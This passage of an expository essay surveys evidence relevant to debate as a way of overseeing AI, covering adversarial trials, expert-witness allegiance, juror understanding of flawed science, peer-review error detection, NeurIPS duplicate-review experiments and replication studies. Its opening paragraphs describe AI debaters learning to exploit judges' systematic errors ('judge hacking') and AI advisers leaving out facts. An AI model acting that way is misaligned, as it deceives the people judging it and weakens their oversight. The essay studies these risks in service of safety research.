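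Even perfect play could lead to wrong answers. Some truths may be known only through experience with many examples and may be impossible to defend step by step. A debater might also defend a falsehood by using a word in one sense in one subclaim and another sense elsewhere. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI research from the second half of 2019, includes the idea of cross-examining the debaters. Cross-examination can prevent such shifts in meaning, but prover-estimator debate does not use it.

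Buhl and colleagues expect human error to be one of the hardest parts. They treat debate as a fast approximation of an ideal process that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask people to judge each one. If those judgments are wrong, an accurate approximation will be wrong too. Random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones, which is called judge hacking. Judges who are wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask them might still be wrong in most debates if the debaters learn to steer towards that 1%.

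A debate can tolerate some of these errors if, for instance, the critic may overrule a small share of the judge's answers, so that only arguments that survive such changes can win. But someone would still have to estimate how often judges are wrong on the questions debaters actually put to them. Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can yet support a strong safety argument.

More mathematics cannot establish how accurate a particular group of judges is, or whether a particular AI system is really trying to win. Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the judges' decisions with known answers. Judges who do well in these trials may do worse on questions without known answers, where researchers can look for familiar biases but could miss unfamiliar ones. The economic models likewise cannot establish whether jurors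 are as suspicious of a litigant's silence as they should be, which researchers would need to test in experiments with real people.

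## Experiments on trials and expert witnesses

People are not suspicious enough of silence for unravelling to work. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran a disclosure game in which a sender could either report a private fact truthfully or report nothing. Receivers trusted silent senders too much, and some senders exploited this by withholding bad news. When the experimenters revealed after each round what the silent senders had withheld, behaviour slowly moved towards full disclosure. Jurors do not get this practice, since most decide a single case and never find out whether they were right.

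### What opposing advocates add

In theory, a trusting judge needs an opponent to point out what the first party left out. In 1972, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, with their student Allan Lind, tested whether having opposing presenters also reduces the effect of a judge's initial bias. They gave some mock judges a reason to expect that the defendant was guilty, then had the facts of a case presented either by two people who each argued one side (the adversarial version) or by one person who presented everything (the inquisitorial version). The initial bias affected the mock judges' decisions significantly less when there were two presenters.

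The inquisitorial version in the 1972 experiment did not closely resemble a continental court. According to Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, a continental judge reads a file on the witnesses beforehand, lets each witness tell the story and then asks most of the questions. The mock judges only listened. The experiment is therefore good evidence that splitting a presentation between two people helps counter prejudice, but it provides little evidence about whether an active judge would do as well.

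The same team then studied how advocates gather evidence. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes an experiment in which 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about a man who had stabbed a friend during a fight. Each student could buy facts in five rounds, at a rising price, and then chose which to pass on to the judge. Half the students represented a client and believed their pay depended partly on winning. The experimenters asked the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

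The advocates searched significantly harder than the students who worked for the court only when most of the facts were against their clients. When 25% of the facts were favourable, advocates who faced another advocate bought an average of 27.5 facts, while students who worked for the court, and believed their counterpart did too, bought 19.0. When half or three quarters of the facts were favourable, the two roles did not differ significantly. The advocates also passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, whereas the students who worked for the court passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly the proportions they had found.

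A rough calculation shows how these two habits combine. When 75% of the facts favoured one side, the advocate with the stronger case bought 17.0 facts and the advocate with the weaker case bought 27.5. If each passed on only the helpful facts, and they never found the same one, the judge would hear about thirteen facts for the stronger side and seven for the weaker. The weaker side would then supply 35% of the evidence the judge heard, although only 25% of the facts supported it. This is useful if the early evidence was misleading, but otherwise it makes a bad case look better than it is.

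Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, studied disputes in which the party who deserved to lose knew a discrediting fact. In the adversarial sessions, the parties controlled all the evidence and questioning while a referee listened and decided. In the inquisitorial sessions, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses. Under the rules, anyone who lied or embellished lost their entire potential payoff.

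When only the party with something to hide knew the hidden fact, inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions. When the other party had a clue about it, adversarial procedure did better on both measures. This is probably because a party with a clue in an adversarial hearing can ask a pointed question that the other side must answer or risk the penalty. In an inquisitorial hearing, the same party has to hope that the referee will ask it. Without a clue, the party doesn't know what to ask, and a referee who is free to question both sides is more likely to find the fact.

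An AI adviser whose analysis nobody else has seen resembles the party with a private fact. An opponent who knows nothing about the analysis would add little, and the decision-maker would probably do better to question the adviser directly. However, AI developers can often create an informed opponent by giving a second system the same files, the adviser's working and similar training, so that it has a good idea of what the adviser might be leaving out. The penalty for lying is harder to reproduce, because somebody has to detect a lie before punishing it.

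Sometimes neither procedure brings out the decisive fact. Shin's model predicts that an adversarial judge then has the advantage, because the judge can count the lack of evidence against whichever party was better placed to find it. Block and Parker found in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000) that their decision-makers did not reason this way. In the version they published in 2004, inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in such cases. Adversarial decision-makers were also more inclined to divide the disputed money equally, which gives half of it to someone who deserves none.

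Opposition can also fail when the opponents are free to lie. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants played in groups of three for 30 rounds. Two senders saw a number, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender always wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other "negative". Each could report a false number, but paid more the further it was from the truth. Decision-makers who heard from both senders did no better than those who heard from one, while total spending on lies roughly doubled. In the game's most informative equilibrium, the decision-maker would always have been right, but actual decision-makers sometimes believed a false report and sometimes rejected a true one.

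Other experiments on competing advisers, several of which Albertazzi and colleagues review, give mixed results. Battaglini and colleagues (2019) found that a second adviser did not improve decisions when lying carried no penalty, but Lai and colleagues (2015) found that one did when the question had several dimensions. In Sheth (2021), senders could hide information but not misstate it, and competition led them to reveal significantly more. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) fined experts for each false statement and found that competition led to more truthful testimony and better decisions. The safest reading is that opposition works best with evidence that nobody can fake, as the disclosure models assume, and that penalties for lying can help but guarantee nothing.

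People want more from a trial than accuracy. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice a procedure provided depended heavily on the outcome when the procedure was adversarial, but not when it was inquisitorial. A procedure can therefore be popular with the people who win under it without being good at finding the truth, so satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for testing it on cases where the correct answer is known.

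### Experts who know which side hired them

The experiments above mostly treat advocates as partisan and the facts as fixed. In real trials, much of the evidence is expert opinion, and experts may come to favour the side that is paying them, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. This effect is hard to measure in real cases because, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, lawyers deliberately look for experts who are likely to support them, so the two sides' experts could have differed before anyone hired them.

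Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues got round this with a deception, which they report in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They trained forensic psychologists and psychiatrists for two days to score the risk posed by sex offenders. A few weeks later, 108 of them came back for what they believed was paid consulting work. A real lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts then scored the same case files and were paid $400. Only four guessed that the work was not real.

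The experts used two common instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, is scored out of 40 and requires judgments such as whether someone is superficially charming. The Static-99R relies less on the evaluator's judgment. On the three main cases, experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who believed they were working for the defense. The largest difference between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85). On the Static-99R, the differences were in the same direction but smaller, and were statistically significant in only one case.

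The researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert to see what a court might encounter. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. A six-point gap can matter because evaluators commonly treat a score of 30 or more as a danger sign.

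Because experts were randomly assigned to a side, the gap cannot have come from lawyers choosing sympathetic experts or from experts choosing the side they already agreed with. The effect is probably larger in real cases, where experts may work with a lawyer for months and collect their own information. But the gap was an average, and individual scores overlapped. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) reports that scores in one case ranged from about 12 to 35 among prosecution experts and from about 17 to 34 among defence experts. A judge who saw one score could not have told which side it came from, or whether that expert was biased. The experts were no better at recognising the problem, as those in public employment thought private practitioners were more vulnerable, and experienced experts blamed inexperience.

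Selection probably adds to the effect. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose work they would accept in death penalty cases. About 68% would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. The 9% were more strongly opposed to the death penalty than those who would work for anyone. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 evaluators and found that how they report the same type of score is also related to the side they usually work for.

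Later experiments suggest that allegiance is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, and that it affects what experts emphasise more than what they conclude. In 2016 Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a child. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, the experts' planned testimony favoured the side that had hired them, but only when the interview was reasonably good. When it was highly suggestive, even the experts hired by the prosecution concentrated on its faults. Which side hired the experts had no significant effect on how accurate they thought the child was.

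Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar result with 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Participants rated a witness about equally credible whichever side had hired them, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the witness than those working for the victim's side. Having participants compare rival explanations in a table, a structured method from intelligence analysis, did not reduce this difference. Two earlier teams that asked mock experts to consider alternative explanations also had little success, although one of them struggled to produce allegiance to the hiring side at all.

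Asking people to be objective does not seem to help much. Spamann (2024) had law students argue one side of a case and then make a prediction about it. Reminding them to answer as a neutral observer had no detectable effect on their bias towards the side they had argued. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of research on lawyers and others in the legal system, describes a similar bias towards their own side in how they interpret evidence and what they believe. An honest expert can therefore mislead a court, and punishing deliberate lies will not prevent this.

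### Whether jurors notice flawed science

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court loosened the test for scientific evidence and described cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury as "the traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence". Psychologists have since tested these safeguards by giving mock jurors expert evidence with a known flaw.

In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?*, McAuliff, Kovera and Núñez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a summary of a trial in which an expert described a study. In one version, the study was sound. In each of the others, it had no control group, failed to separate two possible causes, or allowed the experimenter's expectations to influence the result. Participants rated the study without a control group lower than the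 sound one, but not the studies with the other two flaws. None of the flaws affected their verdicts.

Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors spot flaws in another expert's research. They varied the quality of a defence expert's research and whether a prosecution expert replied. A reply made mock jurors more sceptical of the defence expert whether the research was good or bad, even when the reply dealt specifically with the defence expert's methods. A critic who damages good evidence as much as bad does not help jurors tell them apart, and only moves verdicts in the critic's favour.

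Cross-examination has a somewhat better record, if the lawyer understands the science. *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors about Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (Austin and Kovera, 2015) found that informed questions helped mock jurors recognise when a study lacked a control group. That flaw is fairly easy to explain, and it was the only one that jurors in the 2009 experiment had noticed by themselves. It is unclear whether a lawyer's questions would help as much with a subtle statistical error. Mock jurors usually read a short summary or transcript, often without deliberating, so the experiments are better evidence about individual understanding than about the verdicts of real juries.

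### Trials of people later exonerated

The truth is rarely known for certain in real trials, but DNA testing has established it for some old convictions. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, read the transcripts of 137 American trials in which forensic analysts had testified for the prosecution and DNA had later cleared the defendant. In 82 of these trials (60%), an analyst had drawn conclusions that misstated the scientific data or were unsupported by data. The evidence included blood typing, bite marks and microscopic hair comparison.

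In the Illinois rape trial of Gary Dotson, for example, an analyst testified that the semen came from a man with type B blood, which Dotson shared with roughly one man in ten. The analyst did not explain that the woman also had type B blood. Her own body fluids could have produced the result and hidden the man's blood type, so the test could not exclude any man. Another blood specialist would have seen the problem immediately, and a lawyer could have explained it to the jury in a minute or two.

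Garrett and Neufeld found that defence lawyers rarely questioned analysts about the invalid parts of their testimony and rarely obtained experts of their own. When lawyers did object, judges seldom acted. Many defendants could not afford an expert, and courts often refused to pay for one. Although the trials were adversarial in form, usually only one side presented scientific evidence.

The 60% figure does not apply to trials in general, because the sample included only wrongful convictions, mostly for rape or murder, and trials with bad forensic evidence are more likely to end up in such a sample. The figure also does not mean that the invalid testimony caused 82 convictions, since juries often heard mistaken eyewitnesses or false confessions as well. The transcripts are stronger evidence about the safeguards, because all 137 defendants were innocent and so every prosecution case contained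 some error for a competent opponent to find.

### Screening, neutral experts and joint questioning

One remedy is to keep bad science away from the jury. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an expert testify if the expert's specialised knowledge would help the judge or jury, and if the expert used sound methods and applied them soundly. A 2023 amendment clarified that the party offering the expert must show that these conditions are more likely than not met. American rule-makers have also considered a similar test for machine-generated evidence.

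Screening expert evidence transfers the problem to a judge, who is usually another layperson. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about the criteria in *Daubert*. Most supported the gatekeeping role, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave Florida judges an expert's study, varying whether it was sound or flawed and whether it had been peer reviewed. Neither difference detectably affected whether the judges would admit the evidence.

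The choice between the *Frye* and *Daubert* tests for admitting expert evidence seems to matter less than lawyers assume. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, reasoned that if *Daubert* were stricter, defendants in states using the older *Frye* test would try harder to move their cases to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. They found no evidence that the choice of test made a difference. *Daubert* may still have made judges pay more attention to expert evidence, and lawyers may avoid hiring experts they expect a judge to exclude.

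Another remedy is for the court to appoint its own expert, who is not tied to either side. Kim's model suggests this can make decisions more accurate. Rule 706 has long allowed federal judges to appoint experts, but they seldom do. When Cecil and Willging surveyed them for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, only about one in five had ever appointed one. Those who had said the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice.

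That level of agreement could mean that the experts were good, or that the judges had in effect let them decide. An appointed expert is most useful when there is settled research to report. In the litigation over silicone breast implants, a federal judge, Sam Pointer, appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported in 1998 that the research did not support a link between the implants and diseases of the immune system. Many researchers had already published in the field the panel was checking. If the appointed expert's whole field is mistaken, or if the expert belongs to one of two rival schools, the court loses the opposing expert who might have pointed this out.

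A less drastic option is to let the parties keep paying the expert but hide which side is asking. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, found that mock jurors considered a blinded expert more credible and were more likely to decide for the side that presented one. Murrie and colleagues produced allegiance merely by telling experts which side they worked for, so withholding that information should prevent at least this part of the allegiance. A lawyer could still commission several blinded opinions and present only the best one, unless the rules required disclosing them all.

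Some courts, especially in Australia, have the opposing experts meet before the hearing to narrow their differences and then give evidence together, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. The judge can put the same question to both, and each can respond to the other immediately. This gives experts the right of reply that Fluet and Lanzi found important, and an expert may hesitate to exaggerate in front of a colleague who would notice. But a confident expert may dominate a more careful one, and experts who share an assumption have no reason to question it.

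Most of the favourable evidence on joint testimony comes from judges and tribunal members who like it, and their approval is weak evidence that it improves accuracy. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, describes three experiments that test joint testimony more directly. They examine whether it reduces clinical psychologists' allegiance to the side that hired them, whether it improves jurors' decisions and whether it changes how lawyers hire experts. Kovera's team had collected the data but was still analysing them at the time.

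### Learned Hand's objection

All these remedies respond to a difficulty that Learned Hand, later a federal judge, raised in a 1901 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Courts call experts because jurors lack the knowledge to draw certain conclusions. When the experts disagree, the court asks the same jurors to decide which expert is right. Hand thought this absurd: "It is just because they are incompetent for such a task" that the court needs an expert at all. He proposed that a neutral expert or board tell the jury which general scientific propositions were true and leave the jury to apply them to the facts of the case.

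One reply is that jurors can learn. Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller argued in 1993 that courts should treat experts as teachers, who explain the subject until the jury can reason about it. The mock jurors who overlooked two of the three flaws had received no such teaching. It is plausible that teaching would work for Dotson's blood test, where the error takes a few sentences to explain, but much less plausible for a statistical model with hundreds of assumptions.

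Goldman replies that jurors can judge the experts without judging the science, for example by noticing which of them leaves objections unanswered. The evidence suggests this is harder than one might hope. Levett and Kovera's jurors became more doubtful after an opposing expert replied, whether or not the reply was justified, and most of the trials Garrett and Neufeld read had no opposing expert for comparison. Jurors know that each side pays its experts, but that gives them a reason to discount both sides' experts.

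Defenders of the jury point out that juries usually reach the same verdict a judge would. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel found that trial judges agreed with the jury in about 78% of criminal cases, and that disagreement was no more common in cases the judges considered difficult. This answers people who want to replace juries with judges, but it is a weaker answer to Hand. A judge is also a layperson in most sciences, so the same witness may mislead both, and their agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

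Hand's own solution has a similar weakness, since a non-expert must choose the board. But choosing a board is easier than settling the dispute. A court can look for people whom neither side pays and whom rival groups of scientists respect, and it can ask them to publish their reasons so that others can object. It still cannot tell from the board's answer alone whether the board was right.

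## Tests of peer review with planted errors, duplicate panels and replications

Like a court that appoints its own expert, a journal editor chooses reviewers whom the author does not pay, but cannot tell from their reports alone whether the reviewers are right. Researchers have tested reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate mistakes and by having two panels judge the same submissions. They have also repeated published studies to see whether they get the same results.

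### Papers with deliberate mistakes

Nobody normally knows how many mistakes a manuscript contains, so researchers plant some and measure what share of those reviewers find. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. None commented on more than five, according to a summary of the trial in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997).

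Godlee mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they cannot see who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither change had a detectable effect on the number of weaknesses they found. One group of reviewers did not know they were in an experiment, and their results did not differ significantly from the others', so the artificial setting probably does not explain the low score.

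William Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, planted ten major errors in it, and received 203 reviews. On average the reviewers found about a third of these errors, and 68% did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

The BMJ, a British medical journal, ran the most thorough of these tests. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that 607 of the journal's reviewers agreed to assess three papers over several months. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They were best at noticing biased randomisation, where the way a trial assigns patients to treatments can make the groups differ from the start. They were especially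 likely to miss errors about the study's context.

An editor usually has two or three reviewers, who might notice different things. If each has a 29% chance of finding a typical major error, as in the first paper, three reviewers working independently would all miss it 36% of the time. But 29% is an average, and some errors are much harder to see than others. If only one reviewer in ten would notice an error, three reviewers would all miss it 73% of the time, and a fourth would lower that only to 66%.

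Schroter, Black and colleagues also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), they describe randomly assigning reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught course or no training. On the second paper, two to three months after the training, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors and the self-taught group 3.14, against 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third, about six months later, the untrained group found 2.71, and the trained groups' advantage was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for scores on the first paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis that pooled this trial with three others, found no effect of training on review quality, although the results varied widely.

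Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper, with 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group doing so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. All three papers deserved rejection, so the trial cannot show whether training made reviewers more discerning or merely harsher. Godlee and Baxt did not include a sound paper for comparison either. This is a serious gap because a reviewer who doubts good and bad research alike, as Levett and Kovera's mock jurors did, would do very well at finding planted errors.

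### Reviewers who stop looking

Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, has cited a test with eight planted errors as evidence that peer review does not work. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, replied in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had been one of the reviewers. Her review listed three fatal flaws, said that the paper would probably never be publishable and offered a fuller list, which the editors never requested. She suspects that many reviewers likewise reported a few fatal flaws and returned to their other work.

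Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper, so the error counts may understate what reviewers could find if an editor asked them to list every error. Stopping early does not explain all the missed errors, though, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop and still found fewer. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of those who did not. Similarly, in Baxt's study, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%.

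Editors need a sound decision more than a complete list of errors, and the BMJ reviewers look better when judged by their recommendations. If three untrained reviewers each have a 76% chance of recommending rejection and judge independently, at least two of them will recommend it about 85% of the time. But these papers were exceptionally bad, and each gave reviewers nine chances to notice that something was wrong. The low detection rate for each error matters much more in a good paper with only one serious mistake.

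### Two committees for the same paper

Reviewers also have to judge whether a sound paper is important enough to publish. Since experimenters can't set a correct answer to that question in advance, they can instead check whether another group of reviewers would make the same decision.

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran reviewing for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, had two committees independently judge the same submissions, about 10% of the total. Their successors repeated the experiment in 2021 and described it in Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The 2021 committees did not know that another committee was judging the same papers.

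| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The chance figures assume that the committees accept the same proportion of papers as they really did, but choose them at random. In 2021 that proportion averaged 22.7%, so the probability that exactly one committee would accept a given paper is

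2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351.

The real committees disagreed less often than they would have by chance, but their rate of disagreement was still closer to chance than to zero. If the conference had run the process again with different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have changed, compared with 77% if the decisions had been random.

Two committees can agree on 77% of papers overall even when half of the list of accepted papers is arbitrary, because most papers are rejected and committees agree about most of those. In 2021 the two committees both accepted 99 papers and disagreed on 203. Of the other 580, both committees rejected 462, and authors withdrew 118 after seeing the first reviews.

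Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Committee members had marked which of their decisions were close, and if these count as agreement, the rate of disagreement falls from 23% to 16%. The organisers later showed some committee members the other committee's reviews. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, their earlier account, reports that 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. Another 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and only 7% said that the other committee had been right.

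Some other disagreements arose because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The organisers do not say how often this happened. They rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered a flaw found by the other committee to be fatal. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the organisers eventually accepted both papers. Fatal flaws therefore led to rejection in very few of the 203 disagreements, although other papers could have had mistakes that neither committee noticed.

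Reviewers were also inconsistent about which papers raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers were probably unsure what counts as a concern, and probably also failed to notice some.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimate how much of a paper's score depends on who reviews it. They split each score into the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general tendency to be generous or harsh, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed the general tendency, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from personal opinion (a variance of 1.27) and half from the quality that all reviewers see (1.28).

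More agreement would not necessarily make the decisions better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. If a whole field dislikes a certain type of work, some disagreement among reviewers gives that work a chance of being accepted.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers. Scores and citations were not significantly correlated among accepted papers. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to attract more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. However, citations are a rough measure of influence and an even rougher one of truth, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted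 papers because their scores are all fairly high. The 2021 results also support the conclusion. If the conference had accepted only the papers its committees chose for talks or special mention, about 3% of the total, one committee would have left out 89% of the papers the other accepted.

### Repeating the studies

In a replication, researchers test the same claim again with new data. If the result does not reappear, the original may have been a fluke, but the second study may also have missed a real effect or tested people who differ from the first group in a relevant way. Replications are therefore more informative about a large collection of papers than about any one of them.

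The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 studies from leading psychology journals. The replicators judged that 39% of the replications matched the original results (reported in The New York Times, 2026). By the more mechanical test of statistical significance, 36% succeeded, although 97% of the original studies had reported significant results. Some of the same researchers then repeated 50 cancer biology experiments on animals and cells, and fewer than half of the results held up.

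A much larger programme, SCORE, published its main findings in April 2026. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for it, and 865 researchers took part. They drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields including economics, education, psychology and criminology. The teams repeated studies from 164 papers with new data. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the Center for Open Science's summary of the results, reports that 49% of these papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern.

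Effects were also smaller in the replications, typically 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). By a standard calculation, a study needs about 120 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25, but about 780 for an effect of 0.10. Researchers who plan a study around the published figure will therefore usually recruit far too few people.

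Other SCORE teams used the original data to check the analysis. They looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them for only 24%. For 143 papers, they tried to repeat the calculation as the authors had described it, and got at least roughly the same result for 74% and exactly the same result for 54%. These figures were 91% and 77% when the authors had shared both data and code, but 38% and 11% when the teams had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

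For each of another 100 papers, at least five analysts worked on the same question with the same data, each choosing their own methods. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, no clear conclusion 24% and the opposite conclusion 2%. Their estimates of the effect varied more, and only 34% were very close to the original. A reviewer who reads one competent analysis cannot see how much the answer depended on the choice of methods.

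All the papers in SCORE came from journals, so the 49% replication rate indicates how far a reader should trust a published claim of this kind, but not how much the reviewers contributed. Measuring their contribution would require repeating studies that the same journals rejected. If only 30% of those replicated, the journals would be selecting more reliable work, whereas a rate of 49% would mean they were selecting for something else. Many journals have begun to require data and code since 2018, so newer papers may do better. In *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the Center for Open Science has since reported that 46% of 41 claims about health behaviour replicated.

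### Predicting which findings will hold

Editors would have less need for replications if well-informed readers could predict which results would replicate. In *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research*, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) let researchers bet on studies that the Open Science Collaboration was repeating. The market prices correctly predicted the outcome of 71% of 41 studies.

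SCORE tested two such methods on about 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded contracts whose value depended on whether a study replicated. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each paper and gave probabilities, which the organisers combined. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, compared the forecasts with 37 large, independent replications. Given one study that replicated and one that did not, each method had a 76% chance of assigning the higher probability to the one that replicated. The markets classified 73% of the studies correctly and the discussion groups 68%, compared with 50% expected from coin tosses.

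With only 37 studies, the margin of error on the 73% is about 14 percentage points either way, so the two methods may be equally good. Both results still suggest that readers know more about a paper's reliability than a journal's decision conveys. Reviewers and editors had approved all of these papers, yet other people could later sort them fairly well when asked for a probability. The forecasters' task was easier in one respect, because they knew the question was whether the result would replicate. Journals ask their reviewers about originality, importance and clarity, and could also ask how likely the result is to replicate.

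Predicting which claims will replicate has been harder for machines. SCORE also commissioned three automated systems, and Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that these could not distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science then held a public competition in three rounds, starting in 2025. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third.

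In that last round, 61% of the claims the models rated highest replicated, against 29% of those they rated lowest. The models could rank claims to some extent, but their probabilities were too high. The organisers suggest that the teams had got used to the higher replication rates of earlier rounds. The last round also drew its claims from health behaviour research instead of SCORE, and a method fitted to one field's replication rate may mislead in another.

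### When the data are not real

Reviewers usually assume that the data exist and ask whether they support the conclusions. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, benefited from this assumption around 2000 with a series of spectacular papers on electronic devices made from organic materials, many of them published in *Science* and *Nature*. Other laboratories tried to reproduce the results and failed, but such a failure can always be due to a lack of skill or a poor sample.

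In 2002, the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen compared graphs from different papers and found identical noise in unrelated experiments, where real noise would have differed. Bell Labs appointed an outside committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. The committee asked for the original records, but Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of the data files. It found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined, and the two journals retracted a total of 15 papers.

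The reviewers of any one paper had little chance of seeing this, because a single graph of invented noise looks like a graph of real noise. Sohn and McEuen had to compare two papers, and the committee needed the power to demand records. Reviewers would not have gained that comparison or that power by reading each manuscript more carefully.

Some suspicious papers contain visible contradictions, but people rarely notice them. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people to look for contradictions in the tables and figures of a published study of stem cell treatment for heart failure. It contained at least 39, including percentages that were impossible for the number of patients and patients who returned for tests after being recorded as dead or lost. The readers missed 95.3% of the contradictions, and 62% of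 readers found none. Half the readers were medical students, but the typical reader with more experience also found none.

The journal had already sent the paper for review, published it, received complaints, ordered a statistical review and decided to let it stand. The paper described an observational study of 391 patients, but another journal had published identical figures as the results of a randomised trial of 578. Cole and colleagues do not call this fraud, and they stress that contradictions can have innocent causes, such as missing data that the authors forgot to mention.

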